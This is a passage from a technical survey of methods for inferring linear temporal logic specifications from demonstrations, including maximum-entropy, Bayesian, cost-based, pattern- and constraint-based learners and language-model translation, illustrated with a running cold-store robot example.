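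No published work seems to have taken minimum description length for LTL further. The closest idea in a later LTL learner is in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), which trains neural networks to propose a formula for a given trace. To penalise the formula "true", it can check each proposal against 1,000 traces and keep the one with the highest "distinctiveness", the share of other traces that the formula rejects. The average distinctiveness was 0.95. The paper treats 1.0 as the ideal, but a formula that accepts only the demonstration also scores 1.0, and the measure has no size penalty to count against it.

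## Using assumptions about how the demonstrations were produced

In most environments, some traces are easier to produce than others, but a score that counts the traces a formula rejects ignores this. Suppose the cold store's door has a strong spring that pulls it shut. Even a robot that acted at random would then produce p p p most of the time, so the recording would be weak evidence that anyone requires a closed door. If the door tends to swing open and the robot has to push it shut at every step, the same recording is much stronger evidence.

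To use this difference, a learner needs a model of the environment, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among the actions. Options the demonstrator had but didn't take can then partly substitute for negative examples. However, a wrong assumption about the demonstrator can lead to a wrong formula, even if every recording is accurate.

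### Success compared with chance

A modest assumption is that the demonstrator satisfies the requirement more often than random actions would. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, turn it into a probability for each trace. Let r be the probability that random actions satisfy a formula φ, and s the probability that the demonstrator does. Many distributions over traces have the success rate s. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes as little as possible beyond that rate:

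P(w | φ) = P₀(w) · s/r if w satisfies φ, and
P(w | φ) = P₀(w) · (1 − s)/(1 − r) if it doesn't,

where P₀(w) is the probability that random actions produce the trace w. The environment's dynamics enter through P₀ and r. Since P₀(w) is the same for every formula, it cancels when the learner compares formulas, and only s and r matter.

The learner estimates s as the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ. For n demonstrations, the logarithm of the formula's probability is then, up to a constant, n times the score

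s · ln(s/r) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

The score measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. It is the same for φ and ¬φ, so the learner also discards any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance.

In one example, nine of ten recordings from the cold store are p p p, and the tenth is p p ∅ because the robot was careless at the third step. A robot acting at random has the door closed at each step with probability 0.5 in one version of the store and, because of the spring, 0.95 in the other.

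| Formula | Recordings that satisfy it | r without spring | Score | r with spring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fp | 10 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| p | 10 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p ∧ Xp | 10 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Gp | 9 | 0.125 | 1.56 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

Without the spring, Gp is the most probable formula even though one of the ten recordings violates it. It is about six times as probable as p ∧ Xp, because chance is unlikely to produce nine recordings that satisfy Gp. With the spring, a robot acting at random would satisfy Gp in 86% of runs, so nine out of ten is close to what chance would produce, and p ∧ Xp is about 2.6 times as probable as Gp.

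When the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas, the stricter one never scores lower, because its r can't be higher. The method has no penalty for size, so with an unrestricted class of formulas it would favour one that accepts only the demonstrations. Restricting the list of candidates prevents this. In their experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used 930 formulas from a small grammar. A robot on a grid started with the rules that it must reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. From five demonstrations, the learner had to find the additional rule that a robot that has stepped in water must visit a drying tile before it recharges. It found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds. The learner used known implications between candidates, so it had to compute r for only 172 of them.

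The method handles occasional carelessness well, but habits are a bigger problem. If the robot always docks at the second step because its programmer happened to write it that way, the formula Xq has a high s and probably a low r, so the learner cannot distinguish this habit from a requirement.

### Bayesian inference over a template

*Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extends a method that Shah and co-workers introduced in 2018. The method assigns a prior probability to every candidate formula φ and updates it with Bayes' rule, P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ), where D stands for the demonstrations. This produces a distribution over formulas instead of a single formula.

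Every candidate is a conjunction of three parts, with forms that Shah and colleagues adapted from the pattern survey by Dwyer and colleagues:

- always: Gτ for each proposition τ in some set, such as "the hands stay clear of the centrepiece";
- eventually: π → Fω for each subtask in some set, where ω means that the subtask is complete and π says whether the situation calls for it, as a dessert course calls for a dessert spoon;
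- in this order: π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) for some pairs of subtasks, meaning that subtask 2 must not be complete before subtask 1 is.

The user supplies the propositions and subtasks, and the learner infers which belong in the formula. The template can express many household and assembly tasks, but not the service robot's rule against a second pickup, which applies again after every delivery. The template also gives p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp a probability of zero, whatever the data.

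The prior includes each "always" and each "eventually" constraint with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three random procedures for ordering the subtasks. The first puts all the subtasks in a single chain. The second shuffles them and cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 30% chance of a cut after each subtask. The third builds a forest, in which a subtask may have several successors that can follow it in any order. It tends to produce longer chains than the second.

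Shah and colleagues chose a likelihood that needs no model of the environment. If φ has N conjuncts and a demonstration satisfies it, the likelihood is proportional to 2^N. If the demonstration violates φ, the likelihood is proportional to a constant ε, which they set so that one violation cancels the support of four demonstrations that satisfy the formula. Giving more weight to formulas with more conjuncts follows what the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum called the size principle, which says that the fewer examples a hypothesis allows, the more credit it gets for each example that fits.

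Suppose every demonstration satisfies a particular "always" constraint. The prior gives odds of 4 to 1 for including it, and each demonstration doubles them, so after five demonstrations they are 128 to 1. Shah and colleagues compared this likelihood, which follows the size principle, with a simpler one that is the same for every formula that fits a demonstration. Under the simpler one, the odds stay at 4 to 1 regardless of the number of demonstrations. In their tests, the simpler likelihood left the probability spread over many formulas, while the size principle concentrated it on fewer as the data grew.

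The same arithmetic raises the probability of constraints that nobody intended. This prior favors them even before the learner sees any demonstrations, whereas a preference for small formulas would count against them.

The factor of 2 per conjunct is a rough stand-in for r. Shah and colleagues note that their likelihood agrees with the maximum-entropy one if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and each conjunct holds by chance with probability one half, independently of the others. Neither condition on the conjuncts holds in general. Gp and Fp each count as one conjunct, so the demonstration p p p supports them equally, although random actions satisfy Fp more often. The orderings within a chain are not independent. A chain of four subtasks contains six ordered pairs, which gives a factor of 64, but someone who did the subtasks in random order would match the chain once in 24 attempts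 on average. For eight subtasks, the factor is about 268 million when it should be 40,320. The likelihood therefore overstates the evidence for long chains.

There are too many candidates to score them all, so the learner samples. It starts with a random formula φ₁, proposes another formula φ₂, and moves to it with probability

min(1, P(φ₂ | D) / P(φ₁ | D)).

The learner repeats this 10,000 times, discards the first 100 samples, and estimates each formula's probability as its share of the remaining samples. Suppose the current formula requires visits to the office and the container in any order, and the proposed formula also requires visiting the office first. Given two demonstrations that both visit the office first, the proposed formula has four times the likelihood of the current one. If one of them visits the container first, the learner will almost certainly reject the proposal.

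### What the Bayesian learner found

In simulations, an agent had to visit up to five places and avoid five threats. Shah and colleagues measured the similarity of the learned and true formulas as the number of constraints they share, divided by the number that appear in either. When the true task had no order, the most probable formula was exactly right with ten or more demonstrations. When the task fixed the order of three of the five places, the true formula was among the five most probable with ten or more demonstrations. When it fixed the order of all the places, the forest prior came closer to the true formula with few demonstrations, but only the chain prior had recovered it exactly with 30. In the two scenarios with a fixed order, a run took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

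They also recorded six people setting a dinner table a total of 71 times, with up to eight pieces depending on the menu. The correct formula requires that hands stay away from the centrepiece, that every piece the menu calls for is placed, and that the large plate is placed before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the chain prior, this formula was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations they tried. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke that rule. Taken at face value, the setting of ε explains this result, since the four violations cancel the support of 16 of the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule, leaving 51 in favour.

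Shah and colleagues classify such extra ordering constraints as harmless, and they are harmless for a robot that sets the table. But a supervisor who used the same formula to judge other people's work would reject four correctly set tables.

Their third test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, labelled as successes or failures. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula included that limit, but it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and to release its weapons, because both usually happened in successful missions.

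One way to account for demonstrators' habits is to measure how often they satisfy a formula unintentionally. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), which uses a logic for arranging objects rather than LTL, estimates this rate from arrangements generated without a specification. A user study found no significant difference (p = 0.87) between how people responded to these arrangements and to ones that people had made without being asked to follow a rule. If people put the fork down first out of habit, a baseline of this kind would show that "fork before spoon" is often satisfied unintentionally and give the formula little credit, whereas a baseline of uniformly random actions would miss the habit.

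The study also compared people's demonstrations and their written specifications with twelve formulas behind a set of example arrangements. Three of the formulas appeared in 80% to 86% of the specifications people wrote in the logic, and six appeared in at most 9%. All twelve appeared more often in the formulas inferred from demonstrations than in the written specifications. The paper concludes that demonstrations are the more reliable source, although people may have copied features of the examples that they didn't care about.

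### Acting on a distribution instead of one formula

Suppose a learner assigns probability 0.6 to p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp and 0.4 to Gp, where p means that the door is closed. If it returns only the more probable formula, a controller may open the door at step four, which has a 40% chance of violating the requirement. If it keeps both formulas, a planner can keep the door closed, which satisfies both.

*Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) offers four criteria for satisfying a distribution over formulas, since there is no single definition, and turns each into a reward that standard reinforcement-learning methods can maximise. One criterion is to satisfy only the most probable formula, and another is to satisfy formulas with as much total probability as possible. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives an example with a fork, a bowl and a plate, and two formulas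 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The best way to satisfy both is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

Hedging works only if a single behaviour can satisfy several of the candidate formulas. A robot that is unsure whether the door must be open or closed while it is docked can stay away from the dock, unless it has to recharge. Errors in the prior or the likelihood also make the probabilities wrong. If a learner counts one habit as evidence 51 times, it will be almost certain that the habit is required, and a planner that trusts this distribution will not hedge.

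### Judging actions instead of outcomes

In an unpredictable environment, a demonstrator can act correctly and still fail. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) shows how much it matters whether the learner looks at outcomes or actions.

Kasenberg and Scheutz measure fit by a violation cost, the smallest number of steps one must delete from a run so that the rest satisfies the formula. Later steps count less, with each step weighted γ times as much as the one before. For Gp, the run ∅ p ∅ p p p … has a violation cost of 1 + γ², because one must delete the first and third steps. To extend a finite recording to an infinite run, they assume that the demonstrator acts at random after the last step. A formula scores well if its violation cost is much lower for the demonstrator than for a random actor. This rules out the formula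 "true", which has zero violation cost for both.

Two versions of the method were tested in a small world with a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and the action "don't try" never does. The demonstrator wanted always to be in the good state, so it tried at every step, and it succeeded once in three runs of ten steps each. The version that used only the states returned "G false", which no run satisfies, in 18 of 20 searches. The version that also used the actions estimated how much the demonstrator's way of acting would violate a formula on average, and it returned the correct formula, "G good", in all 20.

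Even then, G good was only one of several results, because the search keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and size. Some longer formulas, such as G(good ∨ X good), fitted better by this measure. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the user to choose among the results.

Their other test was a vacuum-cleaning robot that followed G((X vacuum) U roomClean). The search never returned this formula, but it returned G roomClean and GF roomClean in every run. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour better because they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour. That is fair for what the robot did in this test, but the formulas aren't equivalent to the original and could lead to different behaviour in another room. The search was also slow, taking about nine hours per run for a world with 77 states.

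Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, also infer a task from a failed attempt. Their agent heads for a yellow tile and never reaches it because the wind pushes it off course, but its choices still reveal the goal. The 2017 maximum-entropy model doesn't suit this situation because it lets the predicted choices depend on events that haven't happened yet, so it predicts an agent that is too optimistic about the wind and doesn't correct its course after a slip. The causal version lets each choice depend only on the past.

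In this model, a finished run has the value λ if it satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. The value Q of an action is the expected value of the situation it leads to, and the demonstrator chooses an action a after the history h with probability

P(a | h) = e^Q(h, a) / (sum of e^Q(h, b) over all available actions b).

The value of a situation where the demonstrator still has to choose is the logarithm of that sum, so the learner can compute all the values by working backwards from the end of the run. The number λ is called the rationality coefficient. At λ = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as λ grows its choices approach optimal ones.

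Suppose the cold-store robot has one decision left. Pushing the door closes it with probability 0.9, and if the robot leaves it alone, the door ends up closed with probability 0.5. If the task requires a closed door and λ = 10, pushing has value 9 and leaving the door alone has value 5, so the robot pushes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. If the task doesn't mention the door, it pushes with probability 0.5. Seeing the robot push therefore roughly doubles the odds that the task requires a closed door, even if the door then fails to close.

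If λ is too high, a careless mistake counts heavily against the requirement under this model. With λ = 10, one failure to push counts 28 to 1 against the requirement, and the robot has to push five more times to offset it. With λ = 2, one failure counts only 1.6 to 1 against.

A more recent approach expresses the uncertainty in the formula itself. In 2025 work on stochastic systems, Roy and colleagues learn formulas such as P>0.97[Fb], which means that b eventually happens with probability above 0.97. For the task F(a ∧ Fb), a sample of size 10 gave this formula, and larger samples gave P>0.94[Fa] ∧ P>0.97[Fb]. Neither formula requires a to come before b.

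### Conjectured labels

A model of the demonstrator can score a formula, but it doesn't tell a learner which formula to try next. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address this with a family of algorithms, DISS, that invent labelled examples. Like minimum description length, DISS minimises a sum of two terms,

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ).

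The surprise h(φ) is the negative logarithm of the probability that a demonstrator pursuing φ would have produced the demonstrations, under the causal model above. The weight θ sets how much surprise matters relative to size.

In their example, an agent on a grid slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for the recharging tile. The learner's current hypothesis is "reach the recharging tile and avoid lava". DISS proceeds as follows:

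1. It computes how an agent pursuing the hypothesis would behave, and finds the point where the demonstration departs most from that. Here, the agent had a direct path to the recharging tile and went to the drying tile instead.
2. It picks a path that leaves the demonstration at that point and satisfies the hypothesis, such as the direct path, and conjectures that this path is in fact wrong. With the direct path ruled out, the detour is less surprising.
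3. It looks for small hypotheses that agree with all the labels conjectured so far. One of them says that the agent must dry off between water and recharging.
4. It computes U for the new hypothesis. A better one always replaces the old one, and a worse one does so with a probability that falls as the search goes on.

If an action that the demonstrator took looks too risky under the hypothesis, DISS can also conjecture that one of the possible continuations is a success. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the better hypotheses it has seen, so a bad conjecture need not be permanent.

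The third step is the familiar task of learning from positive and negative examples. The experiments used a learner for deterministic finite automata, but one for LTL formulas could be used instead. With one unfinished demonstration and prior knowledge of the rules about lava and recharging, DISS found a probable automaton within six rounds. With two complete demonstrations and no such knowledge, it also learned the drying rule, and its result improved sharply after about 15 rounds. DISS took 353 seconds on the first problem and 542 on the second, while a search that tried automata in order of size took 820 and 617. Each round takes a lot of computation because the learner has to work out how an agent with the new task would behave.

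The learned automata still differed from the true one on some sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte and co-workers consider this a basic limit, since two tasks that lead to nearly the same behaviour in a given workspace are indistinguishable there. For example, if the grid contains no lava, no demonstration on it can show that the agent avoids lava.

DISS also has trouble when two actions have the same effect. If the robot can push the door with either arm and uses the left, the learner may infer that pushing with the right arm is wrong and label a run equivalent to the demonstration as negative. The remedy is to treat all actions as equivalent until some hypothesis gives them different values. Habits are harder to handle, because if an agent takes a pointless detour, DISS searches for a rule that would make the detour necessary.

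### Cheaper paths as counterexamples

If the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as distance or energy, any run with a lower cost must have been unacceptable. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use this to generate negative examples. They assume that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any acceptable run, for a known δ. Any run whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then violate the true formula.

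The learner proposes a smallest formula that is true on the demonstrations and false on the negative examples so far. A planner looks for a run that satisfies this formula below the cost limit. If it finds one, that run becomes a negative example and the learner tries again. If it finds none, the learner returns the formula.

Suppose that runs in the cold store have three steps and that keeping the door closed uses one unit of energy per step. The demonstration p p p then uses three units.

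| Formula | Cheapest run that satisfies it | Cost | Ruled out if δ = 0 | Ruled out if δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fp | ∅ ∅ p | 1 | yes | yes |
| p | p ∅ ∅ | 1 | yes | yes |
| p ∧ Xp | p p ∅ | 2 | yes | no |
| Gp | p p p | 3 | no | no |
| p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp | p p p | 3 | no | no |

With δ = 0.7, the limit is 3/1.7 ≈ 1.76, so a run with cost 2 doesn't count as a counterexample. A larger δ is safer but rules out fewer formulas. If the owner only requires p ∧ Xp, the robot may have kept the door closed one step longer than necessary. In that case, a learner with δ = 0 labels the correct run p p ∅ as negative and can never find the right formula.

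Chou and co-workers prove that their algorithm returns a shortest formula under which every demonstration is near-optimal, if the class contains such a formula and the planner always finds a better run when there is one. They also prove that stronger assumptions about the demonstrator's optimality can only shrink the set of formulas that fit. One intermediate assumption, spec-optimality, is roughly that the demonstrator doesn't go out of its way to visit or avoid a region unless the task requires it.

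In one experiment, a simulated robot had to fetch a mug, then go to the coffee machine, then to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner recovered every requirement except that the robot must visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the shortest route on that floor plan passed the coffee machine first anyway. In a second floor plan, the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal, and that extra distance was enough for the learner to recover the whole formula.

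In another experiment, a person used virtual reality to show a seven-jointed robot arm how to prepare a drink, in two demonstrations with δ = 0.7. The learner recovered the correct formula after three rounds of about 30 minutes each. Both demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task, which the formula left out. A learner based on the size principle would have tended to include the region because every demonstration visited it. Here the visits weren't evidence that the task required the region, because they didn't increase the quantity the demonstrator was assumed to minimize.

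The method therefore doesn't mistake a habit for a requirement if the habit adds no cost, but it does if the habit adds more cost than δ allows. It also requires knowledge of the demonstrator's cost function. Chou and co-workers can learn some of this function along with the formula, but the general procedure may then have to try infinitely many candidates and never finish. In the cold store, if closing the door adds no cost, no run has a lower cost than p p p, so the learner can't rule out any formula that fits.

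## Narrowing the choice with patterns, constraints and explanations

The owner of the cold store usually knows something that no recording contains, for instance that the rule about the door applies at every step. This rules out p, Xp, Fp and p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, whatever the demonstrations look like. The owner can pass this knowledge on by choosing a pattern for the formula, constraining its form, or explaining the requirement in ordinary language.

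### Fixed patterns

*General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) presents Texada, a tool that takes a log of program traces and a pattern such as G(x → XFy), "x is always followed by y". Texada replaces x and y with events from the log in every possible way and returns every resulting formula that is true on all the traces. With N kinds of event in the log and M variables in the pattern, there are about N^M formulas to check.

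One of their examples is a log of four login sessions:

- login attempt, guest login, authorization failed, authorized
- login attempt, authorization failed, login attempt, authorization failed
- login attempt, authorization failed, login attempt, authorized
- login attempt, authorization failed, login attempt, guest login, authorized

If x and y must stand for different events, the pattern has 12 instances. Eleven are false on at least one session, and only G(guest login → XF authorized) remains.

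Only two of the sessions include a guest login, so there is little evidence for this formula. Texada can report a formula's "support potential", which is the number of steps at which it could have failed, and its "support", which is the number of those steps at which it didn't. For this formula, both are 2. A formula that is true only because its trigger never occurs, such as G(q → p) on the demonstration p p p, has a support potential of 0.

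A pattern reduces the number of candidate formulas, but a formula that matches the pattern can still hold in the log only by coincidence. In *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh analysed 87 traces of a program that uses a stack, where "push" adds an item and "pop" removes one. Texada found that a pop came before the first push in every trace that had a push. Nobody would require a program to remove an item before adding any, and Lemieux and Beschastnikh treated the result as a reason to check whether the program guards against popping an empty stack. They warn that correct and incorrect formulas can be hard to tell apart, and say that Texada was useful in their examples because they knew precisely what they were looking for.

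On the trace p p p, the pattern Gx gives Gp, the pattern Fx gives Fp, and x ∧ Xx ∧ XXx gives p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp. The person who picks the pattern therefore decides whether the robot may open the door at step four, since the trace only confirms that p can replace x.

Some newer tools search a family of patterns instead of a single one. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents GR1MINE, which learns formulas in GR(1), a class engineers use to build controllers. A GR(1) formula requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. GR1MINE takes positive and negative lassos and tries templates with different numbers of conditions. If none fits, it allows more propositions in each condition. It returns the first formula that separates the examples, so it still relies on a preference for simple formulas within the class.

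### Constraints on the form of the formula

Even a pattern can allow too many formulas. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe an analyst who wants a rule that holds at every step of an algorithm with two processes. Let a1₀ mean that process 0 is about to execute its first line. Neider and Gavran's learner may return a1₀, because it is true at the start of every run. A tool that accepts the pattern G(?), where any formula can replace the question mark, may return GF a1₀, which says that process 0 keeps returning to its first line.

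To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS, a learner that accepts constraints on the formula's syntax tree as well as examples. For a rule that holds at every step, they write

root ∈ N_G ∧ l(root) ∩ N_{G,F,U,X} = ∅,

where N_G is the set of nodes labelled G, N_{G,F,U,X} is the set of all nodes with a temporal operator, and l(root) is the node directly below the top one. The formula must start with G, and no temporal operator may follow. This excludes GF a1₀. In the cold store it excludes p, Fp, GFp and p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, so from a single lasso that repeats p forever, the smallest remaining formula that fits is Gp.

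Zhang and colleagues want the part after G to contain no temporal operators, but the constraint as printed checks only the node directly below G. It allows G(p ∨ Fq), because that node is ∨. Replacing l(root) with desc(root), the set of all nodes below the root, fixes this. This small error supports their remark that people without training in logic find such constraints hard to write.

The user can also state a goal, such as using certain propositions as much as possible. In one example, cs₀ and cs₁ mean that processes 0 and 1 are in their critical sections. If the user asks for a formula that uses both propositions, ATLAS finds G¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the processes are never in their critical sections at the same time.

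All these constraints restrict how a formula is written, and sometimes that is enough to control its meaning. Suppose a radiation therapy machine has the rule G(XrayMode → SpreaderIn), which requires a protective spreader in X-ray mode, and engineers want to relax it without allowing anything unsafe. Any formula of the form G(φ ∧ φ′ → ψ ∨ ψ′) follows from G(φ → ψ), so a learner restricted to this form can only weaken the rule. From labelled examples, ATLAS learned G(XrayMode ∧ Fired → SpreaderIn), which lets the spreader be out as long as the beam isn't firing. In other cases, restricting the form controls the meaning only partly. To keep out formulas that are always true, Zhang and colleagues suggest banning implications with identical sides, which excludes p → p but not p ∨ ¬p. ATLAS also can't search for a formula with the smallest language, whereas Roy and colleagues' learner for positive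 examples does.

Zhang and colleagues compared ATLAS with Neider and Gavran's learner and with LTLSketcher, a tool that fills gaps in a template. They counted a problem as solved if the tool returned one of the expected formulas within 180 seconds.

| Task | Problems | ATLAS | Neider and Gavran | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the two-process algorithm | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety rule for a voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
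| Extending a robot's specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakening a safety rule | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

Neider and Gavran's learner had to list formulas until it reached an expected one, and LTLSketcher got one attempt with the closest template it could express. ATLAS thus had information that the other tools couldn't use, and the same researchers wrote both the constraints and the expected answers. The table shows how much good constraints help someone who already roughly knows the formula, but not how often users would come up with such constraints.

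### An explanation in place of Occam's razor

Most people would find it easier to describe a requirement in a sentence than to write constraints on a syntax tree. Gupta and colleagues argue that when several formulas fit the demonstrations, a designer's explanation is a better basis for choosing than Occam's razor. Their example is the sequence q p q p q p p p p p. The shortest description may be that it ends with p, but a designer would probably say that the system eventually settles in p. In LTLf, FGp expresses both descriptions. They differ only in what happens after the recording ends, which the designer may know but the trace doesn't include.

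The argument is convincing for the demonstration p p p. An owner who says "always" probably means Gp, one who says "at some point" probably means Fp, and one who says "for the first three steps" means p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp. A learner that minimises formula size would return p in all three cases.

Janaka, the tool that Gupta and colleagues built on this idea, combines a language model with a solver:

1. The language model receives the traces, the explanation and a fixed prompt with definitions and worked examples, and proposes five formulas. The prompt includes rules of thumb, such as using G for "always" and F for "eventually".
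2. Janaka computes a graded score for each formula on the traces. If the best average score reaches a threshold, it accepts that formula.
3. Otherwise it combines the best formulas into one syntax tree and replaces randomly chosen nodes with gaps.
4. The solver fills the gaps with the operators and propositions that give the highest score.

In one case, the explanation was that whenever a user logs in (p), they remain logged in (q) until their session expires (r) or they log out (s). The intended formula was G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). ChatGPT 4.0, the model in the experiments, proposed F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), which is true if there is any step at which nobody logs in. Janaka changed it to G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))). The score rose from 0.60 to 8.79, and the researchers' manual grade, nominally from 1 to 5, rose from 0.75 to 4.25.

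The repaired formula is much closer but still wrong, because the inner G requires a logout or an expiry at or after every later step. A trace in which a user logs in once, logs out and never returns satisfies the intended formula but violates the repaired one.

### What the Janaka experiments found

Gupta and colleagues tested Janaka on 17 formulas. They generated traces from each formula and wrote a description of it by hand. They judged the final formula good enough to express the original's intent in 16 cases, and in the other the language model produced nothing useful. The solver's repair improved the formula in 12 cases.

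They also removed parts of the input to see what each contributed. With the explanation but no traces, the language model still produced reasonable formulas, although adding the traces gave better ones in 10 cases and equally good ones in 3. With the traces but no explanation, it produced little that was useful, and they left those results out. Given the traces and an empty template, the solver found no useful formula before the time limit. The explanation seems to have contributed the most. But none of these tests used a learner that returns a smallest consistent formula, so the comparison with Occam's razor is still an untested argument.

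The descriptions were also unusually helpful. One includes the phrase "if either a window (a) or a door (b) is opened" and follows the formula's operators in order, with a letter for every proposition, so it is close to a formula in words. The owner of a real cold store would be vaguer and might not mention the propositions that the traces record.

The home security case that this description belongs to also shows how little the scores and grades guarantee. The intended formula was G((a ∨ b) → X(c U (d ∧ Fe))), meaning that after someone opens a window or door, the system checks for motion (c) until it identifies an intruder (d) and eventually sounds an alarm (e). With one of Janaka's two scores, the repair raised the score from 1.72 to 4.97 while the grade fell from 3.75 to 2.50. With the other, it produced

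G((a ∨ b) → F(Gc → (d ∧ Fe))),

which received the full grade of 5. Yet this formula is true if someone opens a window and the system does nothing at all, because Gc is then false and the inner implication holds. The intended formula is false on that run. A check for equivalence would have caught the difference.

The drop in the grade is less surprising given how Gupta and colleagues define the task. They require the learned formula to fit the traces, or reach a certain score on them, but not to agree with the explanation. The explanation influences where the search starts, but the solver can then move away from it.

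### Language models as translators in 2025 and 2026

The Janaka results come from 2024 models. Most later work gives the language model only text and asks for a formula. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on sentences from textbooks, research papers and other sources, and used a model checker to check whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. The models were better at writing well-formed formulas than at getting the meaning right. Detailed prompts helped, and performance improved substantially when the models were asked to complete Python code that builds the formula.

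Danso and colleagues also asked the models whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. The models made some mistakes even with access to a Python interpreter, which reduces the task to running a program. A learner that combines text with demonstrations should therefore leave this check to ordinary software, as Janaka does.

In a separate test on 56 security requirements, the most common error was a temporal operator with the wrong scope. In Janaka's experiments, for example, ChatGPT was given a description of G((p → Fq) ∧ (r → Gs)) without traces and produced G(p ∧ r) → (Fq ∧ (r ∧ Gs)). The first G covers only the condition, so the formula is true on every run in which p or r is false even once.

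Other studies report a similar gap between form and meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose output was well-formed in 93.7% of cases but equivalent to the intended formula in only 27.8%. The output passed all the automatic checks (well-formed, satisfiable and not trivially true) in 86.2% of cases, so at least 58% of the formulas passed every check and still had the wrong meaning. The best general-purpose model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples in the prompt, produced an equivalent formula in 15.4% of cases. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o without examples translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

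What makes translation difficult may change more slowly than the models' scores. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. The models succeeded less often as formulas grew larger or nested temporal operators more deeply, while sentence length had a less consistent effect. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) break the translation into questions with fixed sets of answers instead of generating free text. A classifier can answer these questions on a robot with little computing power.

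Demonstrations can catch translations that are too strict. One of GPT-4o's aerospace formulas required an output to change as soon as the system entered a certain mode, although the requirement allowed a delay, so a single correct run with a delay would refute the formula. But no correct run can refute a translation that is too weak, such as one that leaves out the G in Gp.

### Ambiguous explanations and conflicts with the traces

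One objection to Gupta and colleagues is that an explanation can also fit several formulas. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) distinguish this ambiguity from mistranslation. They call a requirement ambiguous if different experts would accept formulas with different meanings, and a formula erroneous if no expert would accept it. Better language models should produce fewer erroneous formulas, but they can't remove ambiguity in the requirement itself.

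Their main example is an aircraft requirement that says, roughly, that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup". The requirement doesn't specify when the pull-up has to start or how long it has to last, and their tool, ARTEMIS, finds nine candidate readings of that phrase. "Exceeding sensor limits" could refer to the first time this happens or to every time. These two phrases alone give up to 18 combinations.

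ARTEMIS has a language model rewrite each requirement in a restricted form of English that has a fixed translation into LTL. Mendoza and colleagues report that this made translation 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods. ARTEMIS keeps the different readings of a requirement as candidates, and the user chooses between them by judging short traces.

Existing demonstrations can also sometimes settle which formula an instruction means. Suppose the owner of the cold store says, "Keep the door closed until the robot docks." This could mean p U q, which requires the robot to dock, or (p U q) ∨ Gp, which doesn't. If p p p is a complete and correct run, the robot finished without docking, so the run violates p U q and only the weaker reading remains. If somebody switched the camera off after three steps, the robot may have docked later, and both readings are still possible.

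A trace can also seem to conflict with a correct description only because the recording stopped. In one worked example in Janaka's prompt, the description says that whenever a room is occupied and dark, motion sensors activate and emergency lights come on at the next step. The matching formula is G((p ∧ q) → (r ∧ Xs)). Three of the eight traces end while the room is occupied and dark, so they have no next step and the formula is false on them in LTLf. ChatGPT missed this when it analysed the same traces. It reported several steps at which the sensors failed to activate, although the traces contain no such steps, and still endorsed the formula.

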